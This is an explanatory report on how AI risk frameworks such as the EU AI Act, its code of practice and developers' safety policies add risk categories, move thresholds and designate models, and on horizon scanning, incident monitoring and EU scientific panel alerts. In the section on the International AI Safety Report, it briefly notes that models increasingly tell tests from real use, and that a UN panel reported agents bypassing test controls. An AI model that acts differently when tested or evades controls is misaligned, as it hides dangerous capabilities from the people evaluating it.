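# How shared AI risk categories and thresholds are revised when new risks emerge

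## What the shared risk lists and thresholds contain, and how they can be changed

AI risk frameworks are documents in which governments and AI developers list the serious harms that advanced AI models might cause and set the points at which a model needs extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards. A framework usually contains risk categories and thresholds. Risk categories are the kinds of harm that developers or regulators must assess, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. Thresholds determine which models the rules cover or how strict the safeguards must be. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a model falls under stricter rules. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a developer's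 framework requires stronger safeguards.

Both the risk lists and the thresholds go out of date. Models gain abilities that the lists don't cover, and more efficient training makes it possible to build a dangerous model with less computation than a fixed threshold. Most frameworks therefore include revision procedures, which differ a good deal in who can start a change and how long it takes.

### The frameworks

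The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. It classes the most capable or influential of them as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Article 51* uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model is capable enough for this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros and said the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models.

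The Act does not specify how providers should meet these duties. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025. Providers who sign the code must always assess four specified risks and look for others that their models might pose, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025). Providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance.

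The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It groups an organisation's risk work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no compute or capability threshold. NIST lists specific risks in separate profiles, each of which applies the framework to one technology or sector.

Developers began publishing their own safety frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of them. Eleven named biological weapons or threats and ten named cyber offence, while only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's named manipulation. Three of the developers' documents matter most here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets both the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers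 to publish a framework and comply with it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) began as voluntary policies. The table uses CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Framework | Main risk categories | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | More than 10^25 FLOP for the stricter class; risk tiers that each signatory defines |
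| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Left to profiles | None |
| OpenAI | The same four as the EU code | Three capability tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control; manipulation still exploratory |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | "Critical" capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A written description of each dangerous capability |

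The three developers agree more closely on risk categories than on threshold levels. Each has a threshold for chemical or biological weapons based on how much a model helps people without much expertise or money. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI and asks whether the added harm would be severe. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, and both companies would still report that they cover the risk.

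### Three kinds of change

Updating a framework for a new risk can have quite different effects depending on what changes. Adding a risk category changes what everyone who follows the framework has to look for. Google DeepMind added one on 22 September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. From then on, the company had to check whether someone could misuse each new frontier model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

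Categories can also be removed from a list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that key risk areas were being "downgraded and excluded". OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the EU code specifies. A company can therefore drop a risk from one of its documents and still have to assess it under another.

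Moving a threshold changes the point at which safeguards become necessary, but not the list of harms. In March 2025 Anthropic defined its upper threshold for CBRN weapons in terms of help to moderately resourced state programmes. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". By July that threshold depended on whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose skill is now the main barrier to such weapons. Changes to a verbal threshold like this one are harder to judge than a rise or fall in a compute threshold, and even a careful reader may be unable to say whether the company has become stricter.

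The narrowest change puts one model in a stricter class. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the EU's AI Office. The Commission judges the model against the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of computation.

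Suppose that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Adding a risk category would not help, because cyber offence is already on the list. Lowering the compute threshold would cover the model, but also every other model trained with that much compute, most of which are harmless. Designating the model individually would cover only that model, but the next dangerous model below the threshold would need a separate decision.

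### The four stages of a revision

Each of these changes goes through the same four stages and can stall at any of them. Someone notices the risk, experts confirm it, an authority decides what to do, and the change becomes binding.

Whether a new risk is noticed depends on who can see the evidence. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the channels through which it may learn of an incident. Outsiders see much less. According to CSET, the code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act leaves "systemic risk" open-ended and delegates key decisions about its content to private companies. Those companies may be reluctant to identify new systemic risks in their own models, because doing so creates more work and could delay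 a release.

Confirmation is hard because the newest risks tend to have the weakest tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A danger that nobody can yet measure doesn't qualify, even if it is serious. OpenAI put several less understood areas, including autonomous replication, into a separate group for research. Confirmation can also be hard in better-established categories. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Public bodies also need staff to confirm risks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person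 team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the EU's evaluation unit in July 2026.

Authorities may not act even when they have good evidence. The Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary", without setting a date, and providers can dispute whether their models belong in the stricter class. Companies also face competitive pressure. Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a developer that paused for safety while others continued might leave AI development to those with the weakest protections. Some companies may therefore change their thresholds only when their competitors do.

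The last stage, when a change takes effect, is easy to overlook because it can come months after the change is adopted. EU legislators adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026, but its new prohibitions did not apply until 2 December. Enforcement may come later still. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

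### The legal ladder

How long a revision takes depends heavily on the kind of document that contains the rule. More binding documents usually take longer to change.

Statute ranks highest. In the EU, Parliament and the Council must agree on it, and it binds everyone within its scope. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Below statute is the delegated act, which the Commission can use to amend non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can change both the 10^25 threshold and the criteria for designating a model this way. An implementing act is narrower, because it sets uniform conditions for applying a law without changing the law's text. CSET described such an act as a step in the formal adoption of the code of practice.

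The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* cites guidelines for the rule that a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, though a court may interpret it differently. The Commission can change the 10^23 figure by issuing new guidelines, but changing the 10^25 figure requires a delegated act.

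The code is voluntary and commits only those who sign it, and Meta announced that it would not sign. Signing is an accepted way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but it does not bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, states that only harmonised standards can give that presumption. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. CSET wrote in 2025 that adherence to the code does bring the presumption, which overstated the code's legal protection.

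Company policy is the lowest level and the quickest to change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives those documents some of the force of law. But OpenAI wrote a separate framework for its legal duties, and Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in other documents. A company may therefore revise its best-known safety policy without changing its legal commitments.

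An easier procedure does not guarantee an earlier change, because political will can matter more. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. Legislators amended the statute itself through the 2026 Omnibus to add the ninth, which covers AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The compute threshold, which the Commission can change by the easier route, was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

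### Measuring speed and reliability

Three measures can be used to compare these very different procedures. One is revision lag, the time from the first public evidence of a risk to the date a changed rule or framework applies. If researchers publish a convincing demonstration in March and the new rule applies from the following January, the lag is ten months, even if the authority decided in June. Choosing the starting date often requires judgement. Developers may also know of a risk well before the public does, which would make the measured lag too short.

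A fast revision procedure is of little use if it picks the wrong risks. A missed risk is a serious danger that a framework leaves out or adds too late to affect what developers do. A false alarm is a revision or stricter classification made in response to a danger that proves absent or minor. Reducing one usually increases the other. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It accepts some false alarms, and the burden of unnecessary safeguards, to miss fewer risks. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If an alert proves premature, the company may adjust the alert threshold. This reduces false alarms, but it relies on the company being right that the model is still far from the danger.

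Missing a risk does more harm when everyone works from the same list. If four bodies each have a one-in-five chance of leaving out a particular risk and draw up their lists independently, the chance that all four leave it out is one in 625. If three of them copy the fourth, the chance is one in five. The real frameworks fall between these cases, but they are far from independent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI, in turn, now takes its four legal categories from the EU code. Outside critics also use the code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared it with how eight developers identify risks.

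A shared list lets developers use the same tests and regulators compare the results, and it saves small companies from having to work out every danger themselves. The code's duty to look beyond its four specified risks is meant to limit the damage from omissions. However, the list also draws research towards the risks it names, which works against that duty. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, found that safety benchmarks were still developing, with various initiatives emerging around specific categories such as the code's four. A risk outside those categories is likely to have fewer tests, which will make it harder for experts to confirm that it belongs on the list.

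## How new AI risks are noticed: horizon scanning, incident reports and expert reviews

Several public bodies now do horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of risks that a framework does not yet list. Governments sponsor expert reviews of AI and run their own tests on models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects news reports of harm, and EU law obliges some developers to report serious incidents. These channels pick up different risks, because journalists and users tend to notice harms from products already on sale, whereas a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is visible mainly to the company that trained it.

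### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent expert review began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues published the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The writers synthesise existing research, company documents and forecasts, but do no testing of their own. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior academics, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the writers decide which comments to accept. The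 nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers make no policy recommendations.

A yearly report proved too slow to keep up with AI. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models were new and their implications uncertain when the first edition came out, but millions of people were using them daily by October 2025. The writers had also finished the first edition in late 2024, so its evidence was nearly a year old by then. They therefore introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions.

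The updates have come at irregular intervals. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates the first to 15 October 2025, almost nine months after the original report, and its *Second key update* (2025) dates the second to 25 November. The second edition of the report followed about ten weeks later. The Australian page, last revised in June 2026, still listed only two updates.

The first update to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered five risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the monitoring and control of models. Four of these were familiar, and the update mostly reported stronger evidence about them. For example, one study found that language models could troubleshoot virology experiments better than 94% of the experts it tested. The fifth was AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship,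 romance or emotional support, which received their own section. The second update, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

The report has no rating scale, so only changes in its wording show that a risk has become more serious. In October 2025 it described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. By February 2026 the report said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The later assessment is clearly more serious, but a regulator would find it hard to base a trigger for action on a change in wording.

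The second edition also has a narrower scope. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. One reason was to complement the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven areas, including human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September, the UN panel warned about agents that had bypassed test controls, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

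Expert reviews can also change what researchers study. Participants at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 agreed on priorities for AI safety research, and participants at a second meeting revised them in May 2026. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) took account of the spread of autonomous agents and growing misuse. New priorities may lead researchers to build the tests that later confirm a risk.

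### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading AI models before and after release, which produces evidence that a literature review cannot. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but until late 2025 it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) made two years of these results public for the first time that December.

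The AI Security Institute's trends report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. The institute also publishes individual results between reports. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations. It also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend.

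These results are more useful for revising thresholds than for identifying new categories. Cyber offence was already on almost every list, and the tests showed how quickly models were approaching the capability levels that matter. Testing can also reveal a new category, but usually only if someone has thought of the danger and designed a test for it, or if a model behaves unexpectedly during a test of something else.

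### Incident reports

Incident monitoring draws on actual events, so it can catch harms that nobody thought to test for. The largest public effort is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which separates incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. For example, a conversation in which a chatbot encourages self-harm is an incident if the user is injured as a result, but could count as a hazard if the user ignores it.

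The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the events tagged with AI-related terms. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The process runs daily on events one to four days old.

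The OECD's system is fast, but the OECD does not verify the news reports and acknowledges that they cover only a subset of all incidents. Its description of the system gives the number of incidents or hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older reports, so an apparent rise around that date may partly reflect the new method. It plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

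The AI Act creates a second, less public stream of incident reports. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

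These reports can contain details that no journalist could obtain. But the provider first judges whether its model was involved, and neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to publish what it receives, so outside researchers cannot search the reports for patterns. The definition also requires actual harm. A near-disaster might appear in the OECD's monitor as a hazard, if the press found out, without triggering a report under Article 55. In November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for continuous monitoring and for learning from near misses as well as failures, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The ethics group's research service had published its first horizon scan a month earlier.

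### The AI Office's technology briefings

The AI Office has to present this evidence in a form officials can use. One way is to brief the Act's advisory bodies. The AI Board consists of member state representatives, and the Advisory Forum includes companies and civil society.

The AI Act Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and the Board two days later. Both discussed a review of technological developments that covered AI capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic include the automation of AI research in their risk lists, but it is not among the four risks in the EU code. The AI Office also presented possible topics for advice to the Forum, whose members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

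It is too early to judge how well these briefings work. The Forum had first met only in June, and it adopted its rules of procedure at this meeting. The Commission reported no decision at either meeting to change a risk list. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board expected to meet again in early March 2027, so a concern that came up in late November might wait more than three months for its next discussion there.

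| Channel | What goes in | Who judges it | What comes out | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Research, company documents, forecasts | Independent writers, after outside review | Two editions and two updates since January 2025 | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of models | Institute staff | Trends report, separate test results, private findings for companies | Nobody |
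| OECD monitor | News reports | Language models applying OECD definitions | Public database and trend papers | Nobody |
| AI Act incident reports | Providers' accounts of serious harm | The provider, then the AI Office | Reports to the AI Office | The provider must report; nobody has to revise a list |
| AI Office briefings | Recent capabilities, incidents and uses | AI Office, Board and Forum | Discussion and advice | Nobody |

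### The main scanning methods

Most scans begin by collecting weak signals, which are pieces of evidence too thin to establish a risk, such as a few similar complaints from users or a strange result in a model test. The scanning team chooses which sources to read and how often, and records each signal in a standard form, with the date, the source, the kind of harm and the people affected. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers countries such a form, with 29 criteria. The team then sets aside signals that the existing risk list already covers and scores the others for plausibility and severity. It passes the highest-scoring ones to experts and keeps the rest on a watch list, because a complaint that means little alone might matter once several similar ones have arrived.

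When there is too little evidence to measure a risk, a team can ask experts for structured judgements. The best-known technique, the Delphi method, uses repeated questionnaires. Organisers recruit a varied panel and ask each member privately which risks are missing. They merge the answers into one list and ask everyone to rate each risk. Members then see the spread of ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and can revise their own ratings in further rounds until the ratings settle.

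Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new risk will cause serious harm within three years, and answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%, a median of 5%. The expert who answered 40% explains that unpublished tests look alarming, and in the second round the answers are 5%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The median has tripled to 15% because one expert had better information. If that expert had given in to the majority, the median would have stayed at 5% and the warning would have been lost. Bengio and colleagues describe the method as a way to gather consensus, but a team looking for new risks should publish the outlying answers too.

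Scenario work helps with risks that have produced no signals yet. A team picks a future date, identifies the main uncertainties and writes a few different but plausible accounts of what might happen. For each one, the team asks which harms would appear first, whether the current categories cover them and what early sign would point to that scenario. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report drew on new OECD scenarios and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The report says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, the last if AI began to speed up AI research. A team that took the third possibility seriously would start measuring how much research AI systems do, well before any harm occurred.

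Incident clustering searches for patterns in large numbers of reports. Software converts each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then compares two reports, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

When the lists of numbers representing two reports point in nearly the same direction, their similarity score is close to 1, which usually means that the reports describe similar things. The OECD's monitor finds the ten existing events whose summaries are closest to that of a new event, then uses a language model to check whether any of them belong with it. This mainly prevents double counting. To find a new category, analysts need to group different events by theme and check whether any theme is missing from the risk list.

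An analysis of press reports by the AI Incident Database, a public collection, combined embeddings with software that assigns topics and with density-based clustering, which groups reports that lie close together and leaves isolated ones unassigned. A new kind of harm will be rare at first, so its earliest reports are likely to be among the unassigned ones, and horizon scanning therefore needs somebody to read them.

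Trends within the clusters also need careful interpretation. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage grew for some themes, shrank for some, and rose and fell for others. A shrinking share does not mean less harm, because the number of reports may still be growing. For example, if reports about privacy rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their number increases by half while their share drops from 20% to 10%.

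### AI companions, from press reports to official reviews

AI companions show how long a signal can take to reach an official review. In 2024 the news site Futurism reported that the chatbot service Character.AI hosted characters that groomed users who said they were underage, and others that encouraged eating disorders. It also reported that chatbots were encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a June 2025 study of companions and psychological well-being, cites these articles.

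The first Key Update gave AI companions their own section on 15 October 2025, nine to 21 months after the 2024 press reports. By then, some services reported tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues listed emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm as possible risks, but noted that companions might also reduce loneliness and depression.

The February 2026 edition discussed AI companions under risks to human autonomy and described the evidence as early and mixed. Some studies linked heavy use with loneliness and less contact with other people. Others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. Nine months later, the AI Office suggested AI companions to the Advisory Forum as a topic for advice.

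Almost two years or more after the 2024 reports, AI companions were on the AI Office's agenda but not among the EU code's four specified risks. One of those risks, harmful manipulation, covers part of the problem, but it fits less well when a user becomes dependent on a chatbot that has no particular aim of changing the user's beliefs. The studies disagree, so it is hard to say whether this delay amounts to a missed risk, and a new category could still prove to be a false alarm. Journalists gave the early warning, well before the official reviews.

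### What the channels miss

Existing categories influence what the scanners collect. The UK institute tests models in areas it has already chosen. The OECD's monitor starts from news events tagged with particular AI terms and keeps only those that match its definitions of harm. Even the first Key Update described its subject as risk areas that "have received attention from policymakers". A slow loss of skill or confidence among people who rely on AI could go largely undetected by all of these methods, because no single event would make the news.

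Scanners can reduce this problem by keeping some sources open-ended. Companions were noticed and later given a separate section, so the first edition's categories evidently did not keep them out. But no one can know how many other risks were missed, and most measurements of horizon scanning's accuracy come from fields outside AI.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, and they often have models more capable than any they have released. Bengio and colleagues found that limited access to real conversations was holding back independent research on AI companions. Some of the best figures on emotional attachment to chatbots come from OpenAI, which found signs of it in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be about a million people out of 700 million. Nobody outside the company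 could have measured that, and OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish it.

New laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers should reduce this gap. Several jurisdictions had begun to introduce them by early 2026, though Bengio and colleagues thought it was too soon to judge their usefulness. The laws are likely to work better for sudden accidents than for gradual harms, because an employee or a safety team can recognise an accident on the day it happens.

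The third weakness is that a correct warning can have no effect. In these channels, only providers that must report serious incidents have a duty to act, and even their reports do not oblige the AI Office to reconsider a category. The EU's scientific panel can send qualified alerts to an authority that can reclassify a model, but findings in the International AI Safety Report are not addressed to anyone in particular, so each government can leave the response to others.

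### The case for non-binding reviews

A good reply to this last criticism is that reviews can be published early because they bind nobody. If each new section of the International AI Safety Report created a legal duty, governments would want to negotiate its wording and companies would have good reason to contest the evidence. The report could then hardly have included AI companions in October 2025, when by its own account the risks "remain underexplored". Because it created no such duty, it only had to show that the subject deserved attention. Mistakes in a review also do less harm, because they can be corrected in the next edition, whereas policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work.

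The record only partly supports this reply. The writers did publish on weak evidence, but nearly nine months passed before the first update. On biological weapons, they followed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already released models with extra safeguards because of that risk. The lack of legal force may make early publication possible, but publishing early also requires staff and access to data.

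Expert reviews can have influence without legal force. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that companies work with the institute to strengthen their safeguards after its tests, and that its findings inform government policy. That is plausible, since developers have their own reasons to fix a weakness before someone exploits it. But the factsheet doesn't give the number of changes companies made or refused to make. A modest improvement would be to require a named authority to answer each major review in writing within a few months, with reasons if it decides to do nothing. Reviewers could still publish early, and the public would learn whether anyone had considered the warning.

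## Alerts from the EU scientific panel

The EU's AI Office must answer one kind of expert warning, the qualified alert. When the scientific panel sends one, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to follow it up. The Office may disagree with the panel, and an alert places no new duties on a developer unless the Commission acts on it.

### What Article 90 allows

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (a risk alert, for short) or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (a classification alert).

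"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, and the panel can issue an alert before anyone is harmed. But the risk must be concrete. A test showing that a particular model can break into hospital computer systems across Europe would probably qualify. A general worry that chatbots are slowly weakening people's judgement probably would not, because the experts would struggle to say which model was responsible and what exactly it did. Risk alerts are therefore better suited to dangers that researchers can already demonstrate in a model than to the weak signals that horizon scanning collects.

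An alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It must also give any other information the panel considers relevant, including information members gathered themselves. Article 90 doesn't require test results, an estimate of how likely the harm is or a proposed remedy.

After an alert, the Commission can choose to use its investigative powers to assess the matter. It must first inform the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information from the provider. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also request that the provider take corrective measures.

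The word "may" in the binding article leaves the European Commission to choose whether to follow up on an alert. *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, makes this sound automatic by stating that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only help to interpret a law.

### How the panel prepares and votes on an alert

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the internal procedure. The member counts in the table assume that all 60 seats are filled.

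| Step | Who decides | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work on an alert | Panel members | None | None |
| Obtain a provider's documents | AI Office, then the Commission | Support of 20 members; the request must be necessary and proportionate | Two weeks for the AI Office to process a complete request |
| Send the alert | Panel | 31 votes in favour | None |
| Follow up or close the alert | AI Office | None; it may close the alert | Two weeks from receiving a complete alert |
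| Designate the model | Commission | Criteria in Annex XIII | None |

Members can begin preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, so the panel can take up a danger that the AI Office has overlooked or would rather not pursue. If at least three members want to hear from companies or other outsiders, the Chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise a hearing. The list of participants and the conclusions must then be published, so the provider would learn what the panel was looking into.

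Getting evidence from a provider is harder. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can ask for it, and members cannot appoint a rapporteur themselves. The regulation gives that power to the Commission in one article and to the secretariat in another. On a strict reading, members who start an alert alone have no right to request documents until an EU official appoints one of them as rapporteur. The rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the documents. The AI Office can refuse the request but must give reasons.

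Even when a request for documents succeeds, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see them, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without having read the most important evidence, relying on what these three could tell them.

The alert then needs a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If 25 experts were seriously worried about a model and the rest were unsure, the panel could ask for more information but could not send an alert. Requiring a majority reduces false alarms, and the regulation justifies it by the consequences an alert could have for a provider. But it may also prevent a well-informed minority from sending an alert. The panel's rules of procedure could make voting easier with a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline.

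The AI Office has two weeks from when an alert is complete to decide whether to follow up, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks on 12 March for another test result that takes three weeks to produce, the two weeks start on 2 April and end on 16 April. The regulation doesn't limit the number of such requests, and the deadline doesn't cover the investigation itself.

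The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert or to tell the Board that it has done so, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel a provider's documents. A rejected alert could therefore remain known only to the panel and the AI Office. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it, so an expert who disagreed with the decision could not give a provider's confidential documents to the press.

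### From an alert to a designation

A designation matters most for models below the compute threshold. Models above it are already in the systemic-risk class, so an alert about them can lead to an investigation but not a new classification.

The panel could send a risk alert about the model in the earlier example, which is just below the threshold but unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The AI Office might then request the provider's test results and run its own evaluation. If the Commission concluded, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, it could designate the model by a decision under Article 51. The provider would then have to meet the duties of the stricter class. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the same route.

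In the European Commission's text of Article 51, the Commission may designate a model after any qualified alert, while Article 52 mentions only risk alerts. The difference should have little practical effect, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and could use a classification alert as the reason.

Classification alerts might be more useful when a provider has crossed the compute threshold without telling anyone. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will. If a provider doesn't, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out, but finding out is difficult because usually only the company knows how much computation it used for training. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to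 verify what providers declare, including their use of compute.

A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is too weak. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. Article 52 also requires the request to give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the original designation was wrong would therefore have to go to the EU's General Court, which can annul Commission decisions.

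A provider may have replaced its commercial model before the six months are over. The delay makes it harder for companies to pressure the Commission with repeated objections, but it also means a mistaken designation takes longer to correct.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not confirmed on its website that it had designated any model under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* concerns a different law, under which the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". That designation puts duties on the service but does not classify the models behind it.

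### The record up to December 2026

The Commission took almost 15 months to appoint the panel after adopting the rules for it. It adopted the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025, opened a call for experts on 16 June and closed it on 14 September. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026. Nobody could therefore send an alert about a breach or a new danger during the first ten months of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, so by early December the full procedure, from alert to investigation, had been usable for only four months.

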